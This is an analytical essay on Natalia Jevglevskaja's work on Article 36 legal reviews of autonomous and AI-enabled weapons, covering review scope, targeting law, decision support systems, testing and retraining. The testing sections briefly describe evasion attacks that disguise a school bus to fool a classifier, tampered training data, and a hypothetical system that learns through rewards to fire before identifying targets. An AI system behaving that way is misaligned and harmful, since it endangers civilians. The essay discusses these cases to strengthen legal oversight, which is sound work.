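# Natalia Jevglevskaja on legal reviews of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

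## What Article 36 requires and how Jevglevskaja reads it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a State to check, before it uses a new weapon, whether using it would be unlawful. Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and governs international armed conflicts; 174 States are party to it. Some weapons, such as chemical weapons and landmines, are banned or restricted by their own treaties, but most of the weapons armies own are covered by general rules, such as the bans on inherently indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Those rules are abstract, and Article 36 requires each State to apply them to specific weapons, such as a particular mortar or missile. This check is called an Article 36 review.

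Natalia Jevglevskaja, a research fellow in law at UNSW Sydney, studied law at Heidelberg and Utrecht, took her doctorate at the University of Melbourne and worked at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra. Her dissertation became a book on this duty, *International Law and Weapons Review*, which Cambridge University Press published in December 2021, with a paperback in April 2026. In the book, she argues that Article 36 is broad enough to cover new military technology and flexible enough to let each State organise its reviews as it likes. She also argues that its scope depends on how States choose to read it, so the interpretation of single words matters a good deal.

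### How she reads a treaty

Lawyers interpret treaties under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose, with the drafting papers as a secondary aid. In the chapter *Interpretative Methodology* (2021), Jevglevskaja argues that interpreters of the law of armed conflict have mostly stated their conclusions without showing how they reached them, and that the Vienna rules have gaps. To address this, she borrows the idea of "interpretative communities" from the literary theorist Stanley Fish. On her account, an interpreter chooses one of several possible meanings and tries to persuade the relevant community to accept it. For Article 36, that community includes States, courts, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), non-governmental organisations and legal, military and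 academic experts.

For most of the article's key phrases, Jevglevskaja considers the ordinary meaning, State practice, scholars' suggestions and the drafting papers before proposing her own reading. She interviewed legal and defence officers in eleven countries to learn about State practice. William Boothby, the weapons-law scholar who wrote the book's foreword, considers such evidence vital because States will only adopt a reading that makes practical sense to them. However, all eleven countries are European or English-speaking, and one, the United States, is not a party to the Protocol. Jevglevskaja also records public statements by Russia and Israel, and the scepticism of India, China and Brazil, but she learned how reviews work from a fairly like-minded group.

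### Where the article came from

The history of Article 36 is little help in interpreting it. In the chapter *Article 36* (2021), Jevglevskaja examines 13 earlier instruments on the use of weapons, starting with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles. She finds no compliance mechanism resembling Article 36 in any of them. In *Legal Review of New Weapons* (written in 2017, published in 2021), she had already concluded that the rule did not grow out of any continuous development in States' thinking.

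In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), Russell Buchan, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, disagrees with Jevglevskaja and treats the 1868 Declaration as an earlier legal review obligation. Jevglevskaja seems to be right. In the Declaration's closing passage, the parties reserve the possibility of reaching an understanding about future improvements in armament. That is a plan to negotiate together, and it doesn't require any State to examine its own weapons.

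States negotiated Article 36 at a diplomatic conference between 1974 and 1977, and the official records give no clear account of why they wanted it. Jevglevskaja nonetheless finds enough evidence in the drafting materials to name Germany and the United Kingdom as the key States behind it. Since 1961, West Germany's rules on land warfare had required weapons development to comply with existing law, and she conjectures that these rules "might well be" the predecessor of Article 36.

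### A new weapon, means or method

The duty concerns "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", but the Protocol defines none of these terms. In the chapter *Interpreting Article 36* (2021), Jevglevskaja defines the object of review by harm. It includes technology designed to damage objects or injure people, and technology that armed forces use for that purpose in certain circumstances. A device meant to cause a non-lethal injury is still a weapon, and may kill anyway. She finds support for this definition in state practice. States word their definitions differently, but she wrote in 2024 that those that review conscientiously all look at capabilities meant to injure, kill, damage or destroy.

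A test of this kind does not go out of date as technology changes, but it is harder to apply to equipment that hurts nobody by itself, such as a radar. Buchan classes radar as a "means" of warfare, adopting a definition that covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. The Netherlands and Switzerland take a similar view of parts, and hold that a targeting sensor installed in a missile system belongs in the review of that system. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. According to a 2022 post on the ICRC's blog, non-weaponised items are neglected partly because the common label "weapons review" suggests that the article leaves them out, although the text also names means and methods. Jevglevskaja's reading can include some of this equipment through the words about use "in certain circumstances", but how much is open to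 argument.

Jevglevskaja concedes that certain cyber capabilities will escape review, however devastating their consequences, as long as States read "attack" narrowly. The law of armed conflict defines an attack as an act of violence. Buchan cites France, Germany and Japan among the States that take a wider view, on which an operation can be an attack if it disables a computer system or deletes data. The same software may therefore need a review in one country but not in another, even if both governments apply Article 36 in good faith.

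"Method" refers to the way forces use weapons. Jevglevskaja includes tactics, techniques and procedures when forces resort to them "on a structural basis", which excludes something a single platoon improvises once. Buchan's examples include high-altitude bombing and sending swarms of AI-enabled drones against a target.

Jevglevskaja reads "new" to include weapons that are new to the State, not only those that are new to the world. A second-hand howitzer designed in the 1980s is therefore new to the army that buys it. An existing weapon becomes new again when a modification alters its use or effects. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) also counts an unchanged weapon as new when the State joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. Buchan says a change must be material to require a fresh review. For example, making a drone smaller and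 lighter to save fuel does not require one, but modifying defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks does.

### When and how a State must decide

The obligation applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of the weapon, which covers its whole path from research to service. In the chapter *Interpretation of Article 36* (2021), Jevglevskaja places the duty on every State party and accepts that form and procedure may vary. Buchan describes what review could involve at each of the four stages. A light review is enough when a State, or a university or company working for it, begins to study an idea. Development requires a closer review. A State that buys a finished weapon must make its own assessment, because neither the seller's assurances nor another government's review satisfies the duty. A shorter review may be enough before the weapon enters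 service if the earlier ones went well.

Practice probably falls short of this when States buy weapons. Jevglevskaja reports estimates that many States may simply be relying on other States' reviews. Yet reviewing a weapon early and carefully is in a State's own interest. The ICRC notes that some governments let their reviewers consider likely changes in the law, to avoid paying for a weapon they may soon have to give up.

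At each stage, a State must "determine" whether the weapon is lawful, but Article 36 does not specify how. Jevglevskaja concludes that the law does not require a permanent mechanism. However, States that regularly develop or purchase weapons must adopt "a certain internal approach or coherent national measures". A 2016 post on the ICRC's blog is stricter and calls for every State party to have at least a formal procedure.

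The two positions have much the same practical effect for a country with an arms industry. They differ for a small State that buys rifles once every ten years. On Jevglevskaja's reading, an official there could ask a competent lawyer whether the rifles are lawful when the purchase comes up. Buchan likewise accepts reviews by ad hoc committees or single officials if they have the expertise. On the stricter view, the State is in breach until it has a procedure in place. Jevglevskaja's reading is closer to the text, which requires States to determine whether a weapon is lawful but mentions no institution. The practical worry behind the stricter view is still fair, because a ministry with no procedure may never think to ask. Jevglevskaja's own research also gives reason for concern, since it found "at least twenty" States that review weapons or say they do, which is few compared with the Protocol's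 174 parties.

### Which rules the reviewer applies

The reviewer must test the weapon against "this Protocol" and "any other rule of international law applicable" to the State. Jevglevskaja considers it indisputable that this includes the treaties on armed conflict and the customary law of armed conflict, the rules that bind States because States generally follow them and accept them as law. The ICRC recommends that the reviewer first look for a specific ban or restriction on the weapon, then turn to the general rules, and, if neither settles the matter, consider the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Those phrases come from the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. Buchan doubts that the clause can prohibit a weapon on its own and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules.

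Jevglevskaja and Buchan disagree more sharply about human rights law. Buchan reads "any other rule" literally and would have reviewers apply human rights and environmental law too. Jevglevskaja examines the rights to life, to freedom from torture and cruel treatment, and to health. She concludes that including human rights in the review would probably add no protection beyond what the law of armed conflict already gives, so she sees no justification for it.

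Buchan has the better case on the wording alone. A human rights treaty that binds a State is an applicable rule, and Article 36 makes no exception for redundant rules. Jevglevskaja's argument that human rights law adds little to a review is fairly persuasive for things that wound people, because the ban on unnecessary suffering already covers much of what a right against cruel treatment would. It is weaker for Buchan's example, an AI-enabled system that monitors a crowded city for threats. Surveillance wounds nobody and the law of armed conflict permits it, so the right to privacy could be the most important rule. But a system that only monitors might fall outside Jevglevskaja's harm-based definition. Much of the disagreement over human rights therefore depends on how broadly a State defines what is subject to review, because human rights law has more to add when reviews include harmless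 equipment.

### Weapons law and targeting law

The State must also ask whether the weapon's "employment" would break the law "in some or all circumstances". Understanding this requirement means distinguishing weapons law from targeting law. Weapons law bans or restricts weapons for what they are, while targeting law governs how forces carry out attacks. Targeting law requires forces to direct attacks at military targets and spare civilians (distinction), not to attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to limit that harm (precautions).

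An ordinary infantry rifle with standard ammunition is lawful under weapons law. A soldier can aim it at one person, so it is not inherently indiscriminate, and it causes no injury that the law treats as superfluous. Loading it with bullets that expand in the body would make it unlawful, because treaty and customary law both ban those bullets. If a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian with the lawful rifle and ammunition, the soldier violates targeting law, but the rifle remains lawful.

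In a less obvious example from Buchan, a soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because something rustled has probably made an indiscriminate attack. A soldier crossing enemy territory who fires at movement in that wood, after intelligence reports of a planned attack from it, probably has not. The rifle could be the same in both cases, so a lawyer reviewing it when the army bought it could not have settled either one.

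Reviewers have therefore traditionally left targeting law to others. In *Same but Different* (2024), a post for the Lieber Institute, Jevglevskaja writes that reviewers usually examine a weapon's intrinsic characteristics in its normal or intended use. They may presume that its operators will respect the targeting rules, because nobody can foresee every way of misusing a weapon. During operations, commanders get targeting advice from the military lawyers whom Article 82 of the Protocol requires States to provide.

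Even for conventional arms, reviewers and operators never divided the work quite that neatly. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider proportionality and similar rules as far as a weapon's foreseeable effects allow. A weapon with a very wide destructive radius may be hard to use lawfully against targets among civilians, so a reviewer who approves it should attach conditions for the rules of engagement. Buchan would approve incendiary weapons for use against structures and unoccupied vehicles but not against people. The words "in some circumstances" make such conditional approvals possible. These conditions are instructions to a person, who then decides where to shoot. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so Jevglevskaja argues that its reviewer can no longer presume that the operator will take care of targeting law.

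## What must be reviewed when the weapon selects its own targets

Before a reviewer can test an autonomous weapon system (AWS) against targeting law, someone has to decide what belongs to the system. States have discussed such weapons at the UN since 2014 but have not formally agreed on a definition. Military machines also perform many autonomous functions that have little to do with attack. In her Lieber Institute post, Jevglevskaja mentions navigation, locating gunfire and self-repair, and a single vehicle may do several of these at once.

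Without a definition to rely on, Jevglevskaja returns to her test of harm. The functions that matter most to a reviewer are those that lead to injury or damage: detecting, classifying, selecting, tracking and engaging targets. A patrol boat whose software picks the target and fires raises all of these concerns, whatever the navy calls it, while one that steers itself but leaves the gun to a sailor raises few.

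### Sensors and platforms

Jevglevskaja would review the software that selects and engages targets, along with any other component that may affect the operator's capacity to use the system lawfully. The software depends on what the sensors pick up, and a firing platform that rolls or shakes can spoil the accuracy of the whole system even when the software recognises the target correctly.

Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, start from a narrower position. Both were legal officers in the Australian Army, and they focus on the parts of the operating system that enable autonomous operation and make the law of armed conflict relevant. They would consider the vehicle or the communications system only to the extent that it enables or restricts that operation. The difference is small in practice, because either approach would include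 a platform that makes the weapon inaccurate.

Buchan asks whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon. His example is Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, which identifies an incoming missile, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, decides whether to intercept it and corrects the interceptor in flight. He treats all of this as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identification to engagement. He also quotes a much narrower 1979 US Army rule, which limited a weapons system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Read literally, that rule leaves out the radar and targeting software, where many of an AWS's mistakes would begin.

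### Software that only proposes targets

A decision support system detects, ranks or proposes targets while a person decides whether to attack. Jevglevskaja thinks it "may be cavalier" to leave such software unreviewed, because the reviewer should check that the operator could use it discriminately. She is particularly concerned about complex systems in which several pieces of software perform separate but connected tasks. An operator at the end of such a chain sees a recommended target and may be unable to tell that a component near the start misread an image.

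Jevglevskaja reports that others disagree, arguing that the answer depends on how a State has scoped its reviews and that a State reviewing only "weapons" need not look at decision support systems. She does not name them or answer them directly. Their view works for the United States, which Article 36 does not bind, but works poorly for a State party, because the treaty duty also covers means and methods and a government cannot narrow it through an internal rule.

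Buchan makes the argument that Jevglevskaja leaves out. He follows commentators who would review a surveillance system as a "means" of warfare if it collects and processes information for targeting. This test excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate, but it covers three systems that Israel has used in Gaza. According to the press and human rights reports he cites, Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. People still make the final decisions, but Buchan would require a review because the systems inform those decisions. Klaudia Klonowska, whose work he cites, also concludes that such systems need review, because she considers them at least methods of warfare.

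Applying the review duty to this software may not achieve much by itself. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review. They see the main problem as how forces use the systems, whose speed and volume of output make it harder to comply with the law. A reviewer who assumes that analysts will check every name properly might find little wrong with Lavender. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how many names arrive in a day and how long an analyst has for each, so a useful review would also have to cover the staffing and procedures around the software.

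A tool can also come to be used for targeting after a State has bought it. Assaad and Dorsey cite the US military's Project Maven, which began as a video-analysis tool before operators experimented with it and used it for targeting. A State that classified its software by original purpose would have had no reason to review Maven.

### Copeland's functional approach

After his work with Sanders, Damian Copeland developed a detailed method for such reviews. In his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, he concluded that the traditional process cannot determine whether an AWS is lawful because it does not consider the targeting rules in detail.

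Copeland adds a "functional review", which he describes in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). It covers only the AWS functions that targeting rules regulate. For each function, reviewers identify the relevant rules, the standard of compliance and the setting where the system will operate. They then obtain performance data, assess the legal risk in each setting, and work out how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it. Testers run the system through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, because it may perform a task lawfully in one and unlawfully in another. Copeland would also extend reviews across the system's life, from advising its designers to monitoring it in service.

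Sanders and Copeland compare two uses of a heavy machine gun. When an army buys the gun for soldiers to fire, its reviewer does not examine the rule that protects enemies who are out of the fight. If the army mounts the same gun on an AWS that defends itself, the reviewer must examine that rule and several others in detail.

Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), use the functional approach to decide whether a tool needs a review. They think legalistic arguments over whether something is "new" or a "weapon" may make reviews less useful, and would ask whether international law regulates the tool's functions in any way. Their test would extend reviews beyond weapons to tools that propose targets, because the law of armed conflict regulates that function. But it would also cover programs that affect other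 matters international law regulates, such as privacy and navigation at sea, and few defence ministries have enough lawyers to review them all. Copeland's version, which considers only the targeting rules, is easier to carry out and closer to Jevglevskaja's list of functions.

Jevglevskaja has worked with this group on good practices for legal reviews, but the functional review step is Copeland's. She had earlier argued, according to the published summary of her *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2021), that learning technologies require a new understanding of how reviewers can examine targeting law within Article 36. Australia has since put Copeland's step into its official review guide, and in March 2024 he expected the armed forces to trial it for one to two years.

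### The argument from the failed presumption

Jevglevskaja's reason for bringing targeting law into the review can be set out in three steps:

1. A traditional review leaves targeting law aside, because the reviewer may presume that the operator will obey it.
2. The operator of an AWS may not know when the system will apply force or where the target will be.
3. The presumption therefore fails for an AWS, and the reviewer must examine targeting law.

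The first premise describes ordinary practice fairly well. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough write that the basic questions for American reviewers are whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate and whether it falls into a prohibited category. None of these questions concerns a particular attack. However, reviewers also evaluate how forces plan to use the weapon and may recommend training or rules of engagement, so even a traditional review comes closer to targeting than the premise suggests.

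Copeland explains the omission differently. He says the purpose of a traditional review is to establish that a weapon can be used lawfully, while commanders and users are responsible for what they do with it. Someone who holds that view could accept that AWS operators lack information and still want to leave targeting law to the commander, who decides where and when to activate the system. The United States already divides the work this way. Its lawyers review each new weapon and later review the specific operations that use it, according to a US statement in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE).

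How much this objection weakens the second premise depends on what the commander knows when activating the weapon. A commander who switches on an air defence battery for ten minutes during a rocket attack has a good idea of what it will shoot at, but one who sends an underwater drone to hunt in a shipping lane for two weeks has very little. The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision, said in *CCW meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its remarks to a UN meeting in April 2015, that users have less control over a weapon's effects if it operates for longer or over a wider area, if it relies on broader indicators of a target, or if more people and objects nearby match those indicators. Jevglevskaja's wording allows for such differences, since she writes only that the operator "might not" know the context.

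To decide whether to use a system in fog, even a commander who knows the battlefield well needs the review to establish how often the system mistakes a bus for an armoured truck in those conditions. Without that information, an operator who fully respects the law can still send out a system that strikes civilians. The presumption that operators will respect the law may be true for an AWS, but reviewers can no longer rely on it alone.

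This supports a weaker conclusion than Jevglevskaja's statement that targeting analysis must be "pushed back to the weapons review stage". Some of the analysis has to move there, and the rest stays with the commander. Buchan divides it in roughly this way, leaving distinction, proportionality and precautions mainly to commanders, who can see the situation. He wants reviewers to check whether a weapon makes those rules harder to follow and, if it does, to attach conditions and guidance for the commander, in what he calls a "dyadic process". Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), are closer to Jevglevskaja and would include targeting rules in the review whenever a system makes targeting-law assessments autonomously. They also suggest borrowing from Germany, which combines the two stages by reviewing cyber tools alongside operational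 planning.

The campaign group raised a more basic objection at the 2015 meeting, saying that machines do not make "legal judgements" and that people must apply the law to each attack. If that is right, it makes no sense for a reviewer to ask whether an AWS obeys the rule of proportionality, because machines do not apply legal rules. Vestner and Borgesano's description of systems that assess targeting law is open to this objection. It applies less to Jevglevskaja, because she accepts that the law demands value-based judgements and asks whether the operator can use the system lawfully. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms, chose similar wording in 2023. Liivoja recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* that its members agreed that reviewers must assess whether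 such systems are "capable of being used" lawfully, taking account of technical performance, intended use, tasks and types of target.

The objection still has force, though more for some rules than for others. Distinction depends partly on recognition, which testers can measure. Sanders and Copeland propose a table recording how well a system identifies each kind of target at different distances and in different light and terrain. The State must still choose a pass mark. Sanders and Copeland mention the "reasonable belief" standard that the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied to human attackers in *Galić*, and suggest that a State may want to demand more of a machine. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, which an error rate doesn't measure. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into these systems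 at all. A reviewer may be able to do little except restrict the system to situations in which a person can do the weighing beforehand.

### From a failed test to a restriction

Jevglevskaja illustrates the reviewer's task with an autonomous system that engages hostile vessels based on defined characteristics. During testing, it mistakes friendly fishing boats for hostile vessels because they share certain features. The system may still comply with weapons law, since it can fire ordinary munitions and hit a warship with them. If a sailor aimed the same weapon, the reviewer could approve it and trust the sailor not to fire on fishermen. But the officer who launches the autonomous version may be far away when it meets a fishing boat, and nobody may be able to correct its mistake. The reviewer therefore has to address this failure of distinction in advance. Jevglevskaja suggests adding friend-or-foe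 identification systems or requiring human intervention before any engagement.

These two measures would protect different boats. Friend-or-foe systems usually send out a signal that equipment on friendly craft answers. That could protect the friendly boats in her example if their owners install the equipment. But the rule of distinction also protects the enemy's civilian fishing boats, which, like its warships, would not answer the signal.

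Human intervention can also protect those boats if the person has a clear enough picture, time to study it, and a working communications link, which the enemy may jam. But a system that must wait for a person's approval no longer engages targets without further human intervention, so it is close to a decision support system. A State that exempts decision support systems from review would then exempt the arrangement its reviewer had prescribed to protect the boats.

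Reviewers can also limit the conditions in which forces use a system. Sanders and Copeland imagine a drone that identifies a target to the required standard from 300 metres in clear conditions but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud, and they would restrict its use to those ranges. Buchan's example is an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. He would give commanders a checklist of those conditions. Similarly, forces could keep the maritime system away from fishing grounds. Finding such limits requires a wide range of test scenarios. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes realistic situations in the air, on land and at sea, with legal questions for each, in its *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026).

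In 2015, the campaign group asked what guidance a reviewer who does not consider individual attacks should give a State's own forces. Buchan gives a fairly full answer. He says a reviewer may restrict an AI-enabled system to defence, to stable and predictable environments or to constant human control, and may reject it if such limits are impossible or inadequate. For Where's Daddy?, he thinks the reviewer should warn commanders that striking people at home risks excessive civilian harm. The reviewer should also require them to estimate that harm carefully before each attack, and to consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using less destructive munitions.

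Much of this consists of instructions to commanders, whereas a friend-or-foe system changes the weapon itself, and engineers can also build in a requirement for human approval. Instructions again depend on the presumption that people will obey them. That presumption is reasonable for decisions a commander actually makes, such as whether to launch in bad weather. But an instruction doesn't protect a fishing boat that the system encounters three days later, when no one is watching. Protecting that boat requires either a safeguard in the machine or a mission short and local enough for the commander to know what the system will encounter.

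## Testing learning systems and deciding when to review again

Reviewers rely on test results when they set limits on a weapon, such as keeping an autonomous vessel out of fishing grounds or letting it fire only in clear weather. Those results come from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which shows whether a system does what its designers intended. A system that works as intended can still break the law, so the lawyer has to work out what the results mean for civilians. In her Lieber Institute post, Jevglevskaja calls rigorous TEVV critical and writes that devising it for adaptive systems greatly complicates the review. A system that keeps learning, or that its maker keeps retraining, may soon stop behaving as it did in the tests.

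### Predictability and reliability

Reliability is how often a system performs as intended in given conditions. Predictability is whether people can foresee its effects, including what happens when it fails. A torpedo that fails to explode one time in five is unreliable but fairly predictable, because its crew knows what a failure looks like. An image classifier that identifies ships correctly 999 times in 1,000 is reliable, but the one time it fails it could label a hospital ship a destroyer, and people may not know in advance what would trigger that mistake.

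To give a legal opinion, the reviewer needs error rates to judge whether the system distinguishes civilian boats from warships well enough, and in what weather. Because Article 36 concerns future use, the reviewer also needs some understanding of how the system behaves outside the tests. Sanders and Copeland therefore want States to restrict autonomous weapon systems in circumstances where the systems cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with the law.

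Buchan writes that if a weapon has an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians but there is no sound technical explanation for it, the weapon's compliance "may be more luck than judgement". This goes a little too far, because a long record in representative conditions is evidence even if nobody can explain it. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The explanation becomes important when forces use the weapon in conditions the record doesn't cover, which is likely in a war.

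In their 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja describe four characteristics of military AI that call for a tailored review. Armed forces can use it for many purposes, so more branches of law apply. Its performance can be unreliable and hard to evaluate, which makes its effects hard to foresee. Developers keep changing it, so acquiring it is more like buying a service than goods. Companies also hold much of the data and expertise. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) add that someone may tamper with the training data, and the model could then misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal.

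### What a clean test record proves

A simple calculation, not taken from any of these lawyers, illustrates how much testing a reviewer might need. Suppose testers show a maritime system *n* vessels and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for small error rates.

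A run of 300 trials without an error shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 with one error. If the navy wants the same assurance separately for day and night in each of four sea states, it needs about 24,000 trials without an error. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a system with that error rate has about a 39% chance of misidentifying at least one of 500 civilian boats it inspects.

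The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the conditions the system will face. Three thousand frames from a video of one trawler are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Enemies also undermine these assumptions by looking for errors they can trigger repeatedly. Buchan mentions "evasion attacks", in which someone alters the appearance of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. Once such an attack works, it may work every time, regardless of the average error rate in testing.

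Retraining changes the model, so the 3,000 trials were run on software that is no longer in use. The old results may still suggest where to look for problems, but they no longer support the 1 in 1,000 figure. Moving the system to a new environment weakens the old results in a similar way, even if the software stays the same. A system tested among steel trawlers in the North Sea may never have been tested on a wooden dhow. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, warn that performance may be "severely compromised" when training data does not reflect the operating environment, because the data was limited or conditions have since changed.

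Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. Vestner and Borgesano, in their Lieber Institute post, suggest that reviewers could use military "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for training and testing, and similar laboratories for AI. But they concede that reality is particularly hard to reproduce in either. Even if a simulator ran 3,000 trials overnight without a failure, the result would be evidence mainly about simulated boats.

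### When an update needs a new review

Jevglevskaja distinguishes adaptive systems that only optimise existing behaviour from those that also acquire new behaviours, and she regards new behaviours as a particular problem for testers. A patrol vessel that learns to hold its camera steady in a swell is optimising. It acquires a new behaviour if it learns that boats without lights tend to be hostile and starts treating a lack of lights as a sign of a target, which would endanger any fisherman whose generator fails.

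The distinction is useful to testers, but it is only a rough guide to legal risk. Suppose the vessel's software gets a reward for each hit and learns to fire from further away, before its camera can make out a fishing net. This looks like optimisation, because the software is doing the same task with a better score, but it has also become more dangerous to civilians.

Jevglevskaja decides whether a system needs another review by comparing the updated system with what the earlier review covered. She tentatively suggests that an operational legal adviser, one of the Article 82 lawyers, could handle some minor or gradual adjustments, such as software updates that keep the system's behaviour within the scope of the preceding review. She sees limits to what such an adviser can achieve when an update changes the effects that the system was designed to produce, which implies that the update should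 go through the full review process.

This leaves a gap, because an update may change a weapon's behaviour in ways the earlier review didn't cover without changing its designed effects. Other standards deal with that case more clearly. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the UN talks, the ICRC recommended in 2024 that States focus on modifications that would alter a system's function or effects. A Belgian officer explained on the ICRC blog that Belgium reviews weapons already in its arsenal when a modification alters their function, and that an added accessory can be enough. The United Kingdom's policy, which Buchan quotes, requires further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. The ICRC's wording seems the best of these for an AWS. Identifying targets is one of an AWS's functions, so a change to how it does that would count as altering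 its function even if the weapon still sank ships as before.

States and scholars also disagree about whether to review continuously. Australia's official guide extends the review of AWS throughout their life, including their time in service. Buchan rejects this and keeps to his test of material change. His position is sensible for ordinary equipment, because whoever orders a change can tell the lawyers. But a system that learns by itself can change materially without anyone ordering it, so a State that follows Buchan would still have to monitor it continuously to know when a review was due.

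A State may object to reviewing a system already in service on the grounds that it is no longer "new" and is past all four stages that Article 36 covers. Goussac and Liivoja find a more natural basis for such a review in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges States to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. That duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use. But in a 2018 article that Buchan cites, Jevglevskaja called it "fallacious" to treat the two duties as identical, and Buchan notes that Article 36 covers earlier stages and more branches of law. The point matters most for States outside the Protocol, because a State party can usually treat a significant modification as making the weapon new.

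### Three changes to one patrol vessel

Suppose a supplier issues a security patch that closes a hole in the vessel's radio software. The targets, sensors and munitions stay the same, so an operational legal adviser could clear the patch once engineers have rerun the earlier tests and obtained the same results. Rerunning them matters because patches have side effects. Heavier encryption, for example, might delay the video by two seconds, leaving an officer who is supposed to stop a mistaken attack two seconds less to do it. Fully reviewing every patch would carry its own legal risk, because the hole would stay open during the review, and Buchan warns that hackers could reprogramme an AI-enabled weapon to attack civilians.

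A classifier retrained on new vessel types is a harder case. The system can now attack vessels that the first review did not cover, although a State could argue that its designed effects have not changed because it is still meant to disable hostile vessels. Retraining may also change how the system treats vessels it already knew, so that it confuses a familiar trawler with a newly added missile boat. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests on the old types as well as test the new ones. The update goes beyond the scope of the earlier review, and under Jevglevskaja's test an operational legal adviser should not clear it alone. It should go back through the full review process, although the reviewers can keep their earlier analysis of the munitions.

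If the vessel learns in the field, its behaviour changes during a mission. There may be no update to review, and the State may be using the changed weapon before a lawyer hears of it. According to the blurb of Jevglevskaja's book, international law requires a State to determine legality before a weapon is "developed, purchased or modified". To meet this requirement, the first review would have to cover everything the vessel might learn before its next inspection.

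This is feasible if engineers limit the learning tightly. They could let the camera software adapt to the swell but lock the list of targets, the maximum range and the level of confidence required before firing. It is probably not feasible for a classifier that can change what it classifies as a warship. Ten such vessels on different patrols could also become ten different weapons, each needing its own tests. Vestner and Borgesano say States must apply "higher diligence" to learning systems because the results of learning may be unpredictable. The simplest way is to switch off learning at sea and retrain the model ashore on the recordings. The State can then test and review a fixed version before the vessel sails again.

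### The lawyer close to the operation

Jevglevskaja says an operational legal adviser may struggle with a substantial change, mainly because the adviser may not have the manufacturer's documentation on the system's characteristics and performance, and may not be able to reach specialists in fields such as algorithmic assurance, which means establishing how far software can be trusted. Buchan accepts that commanders can carry out reviews with their legal advisers, but has the same doubts about AI-enabled systems. He adds that front-line lawyers may not know all the relevant law, and that "back-room assessments" by diverse teams may be the only way to get an accurate answer.

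These problems affect small updates too. The adviser can treat an update as small only after confirming that the system's behaviour has stayed within the earlier review, which requires the same test data and specialists. A supplier's note describing "minor improvements to detection" is not enough to show this. Jevglevskaja's division of labour would work better if the first review specified which components may change, which tests an update must pass and what results would require a new review. Engineers could then sort the updates, and the adviser would check their findings against a written standard. Each updated version should always be compared with the version the reviewers approved, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

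Jevglevskaja also concedes that in some urgent situations there may be no time for a standing review process, but she doesn't say what should happen then. Article 36 contains no exception for urgency, so the obvious fallback is to keep using the approved version. That is easy when the update is only an improvement, but much harder when the enemy has learned to defeat the old software and soldiers are dying because of it. This is a practical concern in Ukraine. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) describes an expert exchange that the ICRC held in Kyiv in April 2026, where lawyers, soldiers and engineers discussed how decentralised development and modification may affect legal reviews.

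### The comparison with cyber weapons

Lawyers have dealt with fast updates to cyber weapons for longer than with fast updates to AWS. In *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, Jevglevskaja (2021) identifies the same pressing questions for both: how to bring targeting law into the review, when a capability counts as new, and how and when testing can inform the result.

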